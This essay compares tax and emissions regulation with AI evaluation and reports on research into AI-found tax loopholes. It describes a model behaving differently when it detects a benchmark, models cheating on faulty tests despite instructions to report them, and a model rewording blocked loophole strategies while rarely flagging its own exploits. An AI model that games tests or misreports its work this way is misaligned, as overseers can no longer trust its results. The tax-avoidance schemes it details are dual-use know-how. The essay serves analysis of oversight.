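If a government discovers in 2029 that a group underpaid by €5 million in 2026, it can still collect the money with interest. The minimum tax relies on late collection when it reopens an earlier year because deferred tax is still unpaid. But if an AI agent deletes the only copy of some research data or publishes patients' medical records, a later payment can't undo the harm.

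Many AI mistakes are easy to reverse. A company can restore a file from a backup or undo a faulty change to a program. Some effects of a tax are hard to reverse, too, since a factory that has moved abroad is unlikely to come back. A company using an AI agent needs to check an action before the agent takes it if nobody could repair the particular harm it might cause.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure. Every profitable group has an effective tax rate each year, but an AI system that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 tests without one. If it does, its results look the same as those of a system that never fails. A developer would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster, and those tests would have to resemble real use.

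### Volkswagen and measures built for a test

Scholars of regulation use the term "performance standards" for rules about results. Coglianese (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, defines them as legal obligations to achieve or avoid specified outcomes, with each firm free to choose how. The usual example is an emissions limit, which a carmaker can meet with a better engine, a different fuel or a filter, so it has a reason to find the cheapest method.

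In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat on emissions tests. The software recognised the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. That October, in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), Coglianese treated the case as a warning about performance-based regulation, a popular approach. A later paper by Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, summarised in Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, compares the case with a very similar scandal over truck engines in the 1990s.

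AI models can also behave differently when tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when its instructions mentioned a benchmark. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test, but a model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

The minimum tax is harder to cheat in this way because it has no separate test. A group's rate covers its profit for the whole year, so the group can't behave well only while inspectors are watching. The profit figure comes from accounts that investors also use, which protects the group's total more than the figure for a single country.

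A programming benchmark usually has no such second purpose. The closest equivalents for AI are probably figures that a company would collect anyway, such as how often its engineers undo an agent's changes or how often customers return with the same complaint. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly suggest that the designers of a system that labels photographs on a social network could also reward it for the network's size, advertising revenue, employee retention, and avoiding bad publicity. Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures.

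But such figures arrive late, and many things besides the photo labels affect them. They may also become less reliable once developers use them for training. A system rewarded for advertising revenue may find ways to raise it without labelling photos correctly.

Coglianese's longer article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), advises regulators to compare performance standards with the alternatives rather than reject them, considering how they would enforce each one and what unintended effects it might have. Volkswagen and the minimum tax suggest that a rule about results is more likely to work when inspectors measure ordinary operation, the company can't tell when they are measuring, and the harm can be repaired. The harm needs to be repairable because inspectors will miss some violations at first.

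### When the rule-maker gains from a weak measure

Volkswagen wanted to pass an emissions test that someone else had written, whereas under Pillar Two governments write the measure themselves, and some gain by weakening it. For example, a low-tax country can attract companies with a tax credit that barely lowers their measured tax rate, while another country loses the revenue.

The nearest parallel in AI is a developer that writes its own tests, chooses which results to publish and wins customers with good scores. Outside evaluators may depend on the developer for fees or for access to its models. These incentives are easy to see, but that doesn't show how much they distort the results.

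A developer's interests also depend on what it uses the test for. During training, it usually wants a test that reflects real performance, because customers will notice if its programs don't work. When it reports on safety to the public or a regulator, it may benefit from a test that makes its programs look safer than they are, especially if any harm would fall on somebody else.

Pillar Two gives governments a reason to look for faults in each other's domestic top-up taxes, because they may be able to collect what a substandard one misses. An AI equivalent might be to pay outside testers for each failure they find and let them publish it. Competitors already have a reason to expose inflated scores, but they can rarely test a model before its release. The check on governments is also limited, because the exemption for American groups took away other countries' right to collect much of those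 groups' top-up tax.

Unlike a government, which has to assume that companies want profit, an AI developer can try to change what its system pursues. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it. They come into conflict when the reward the designer wrote differs from what the designer meant. Anthropic tries to remove that conflict, instead of policing it, by teaching its models the reasons for good behaviour. But a model could do well on tests of this training without having the values it was meant to learn.

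### Who fills the gaps

Contracts have gaps because the people who write them can't foresee everything, and because covering every possibility would cost too much. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to settle it later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers leave gaps in AI rewards for much the same reasons.

They imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker could lose money or a good reputation by breaking it, and most people would feel bad about doing so. Courts and social norms have in effect added a term to the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term, so it may knock the vase over.

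A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem, because the boxes might contain medical equipment a patient urgently needs, or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need to consult norms outside their reward functions, as people do.

In tax, courts supply some of the missing terms. American judges can disregard a transaction whose legal form doesn't match its substance, but they don't close every gap. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes the *Summa Holdings* case, in which the owners of exporting businesses combined two tax breaks. Congress had exempted the commissions of certain export companies, and had separately created retirement accounts that grow tax-free. The owners' retirement accounts owned an export company, and the businesses paid it deductible commissions. The tax authority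 objected, but an appeals court allowed the arrangement because Congress had enacted both provisions.

Language models have changed part of this comparison since 2018. They learn from a vast amount of writing about human norms and can often work out what an instruction was meant to achieve. Training may still reward them for ignoring that purpose. The models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated even when instructed to stop and report a faulty test.

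Human reviewers, monitoring systems and documents such as Claude's constitution fill some of the gaps. None of them is much like a court, which is independent of both sides, has to give reasons and can bind later cases. Anthropic both writes the constitution and interprets it in training. Courts can hold a developer liable for harm, but usually only after it has happened.

### Using AI to search tax law

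AI systems can also look for gaps in tax law. In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed that lawmakers, judges and tax officials run their drafts through a program called Shelter Check, which would look for ways to avoid tax by combining a new rule with existing ones.

One example began with a 1974 ruling that when a company receives shares in exchange for its own, the shares it receives have a "basis" of zero. Basis is roughly the shares' cost for tax purposes. The ruling originally looked bad for taxpayers, because a low basis normally means a larger taxable gain when the owner sells. American companies with cash in foreign subsidiaries would have owed tax on a dividend. They could also owe tax if a subsidiary used the cash to buy shares in an American company of the same group, but the law measured that purchase by the shares' basis. The accounting firm PwC therefore devised a plan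 in which the subsidiary gave its cash and some of its own shares to a new American company in return for that company's shares. The cash reached the United States, while the measured purchase was supposedly zero. The tax authority revoked the ruling in 2006.

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested language models on 36 known American tax strategies. The models received the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and had to devise a strategy. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and to 7 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5. When the researchers changed a step in each strategy so that it could not work, three leading models from 2025 still called 12 to 20 of the 36 viable.

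One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, and one loses $10 million while the other gains $10 million. The fund closes the losing bet first, and the taxpayer reports $9 million of the loss. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent. When the fund closes the winning bet later that year, the taxpayer reports only $1 million of the gain. The taxpayer has a net loss of $8 million to deduct, although the two bets cancelled out.

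The expert gave this strategy full marks, meaning it worked under the legal texts provided. Yet Blair-Stanek and colleagues call it "probably a loser in court" in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025). The model had found a gap in the text that a judge would probably fill.

Other researchers first translate tax law into formal rules. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) describes a small model of a multinational group that could create subsidiaries and license or transfer a patent. A program searched for ways to organise the group and compared those that did the same business in every country. If the tax system had no loopholes, they would all earn about the same after tax. Some earned far more, and the best relied on two Dutch provisions used in the "Dutch sandwich", a scheme that companies often combined with the Double Irish. The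 researchers had chosen which laws to include with this scheme in mind, so finding it again is weak evidence of how well the program would find an unknown one.

*LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) also found formal rules necessary, because OpenAI's older GPT-4o detected an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three prompting methods. Newer models do better on related tasks. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), six recent models caught 75 to 83 percent of contradictions in tax cases when asked to check the cases rather than calculate the tax.

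Liu and colleagues tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the remaining rules. A second model simulated the results of each strategy. Whenever a loophole worked, the researchers added a rule against it and continued.

The trained model found loopholes matching 61 percent of the real amendments, and 80 percent in a setting drawn from the BEPS tax project. But the same model found 54 percent without training when it had the same number of attempts. It may also have read about these loopholes, which were all public. In fictional settings, the untrained model found 61 percent and the trained model 52 percent. So the experiment is better evidence that language models can find loopholes than that training teaches them to.

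The model's response to each new rule may be more useful to the OECD. Many of the rules blocked the wording of a strategy but not its mechanism, so the model reworded the strategy and kept using it. Making the scoring penalties 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. When asked to review its own loopholes, the model flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

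Governments have an advantage when they check a draft rule. Blair-Stanek and colleagues calculate that comparing one new rule with 100,000 existing ones takes 100,000 checks, while comparing all the existing rules with one another takes about 5 billion. But a government has to find every strategy that works, and a tax adviser needs only one.

In 2022 they feared that a large accounting or law firm would build such a tool first and use it quietly, so they proposed requiring taxpayers to report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the public. This requirement would not have covered the apparently new strategy found three years later, which came from a model that the public could use through ChatGPT.
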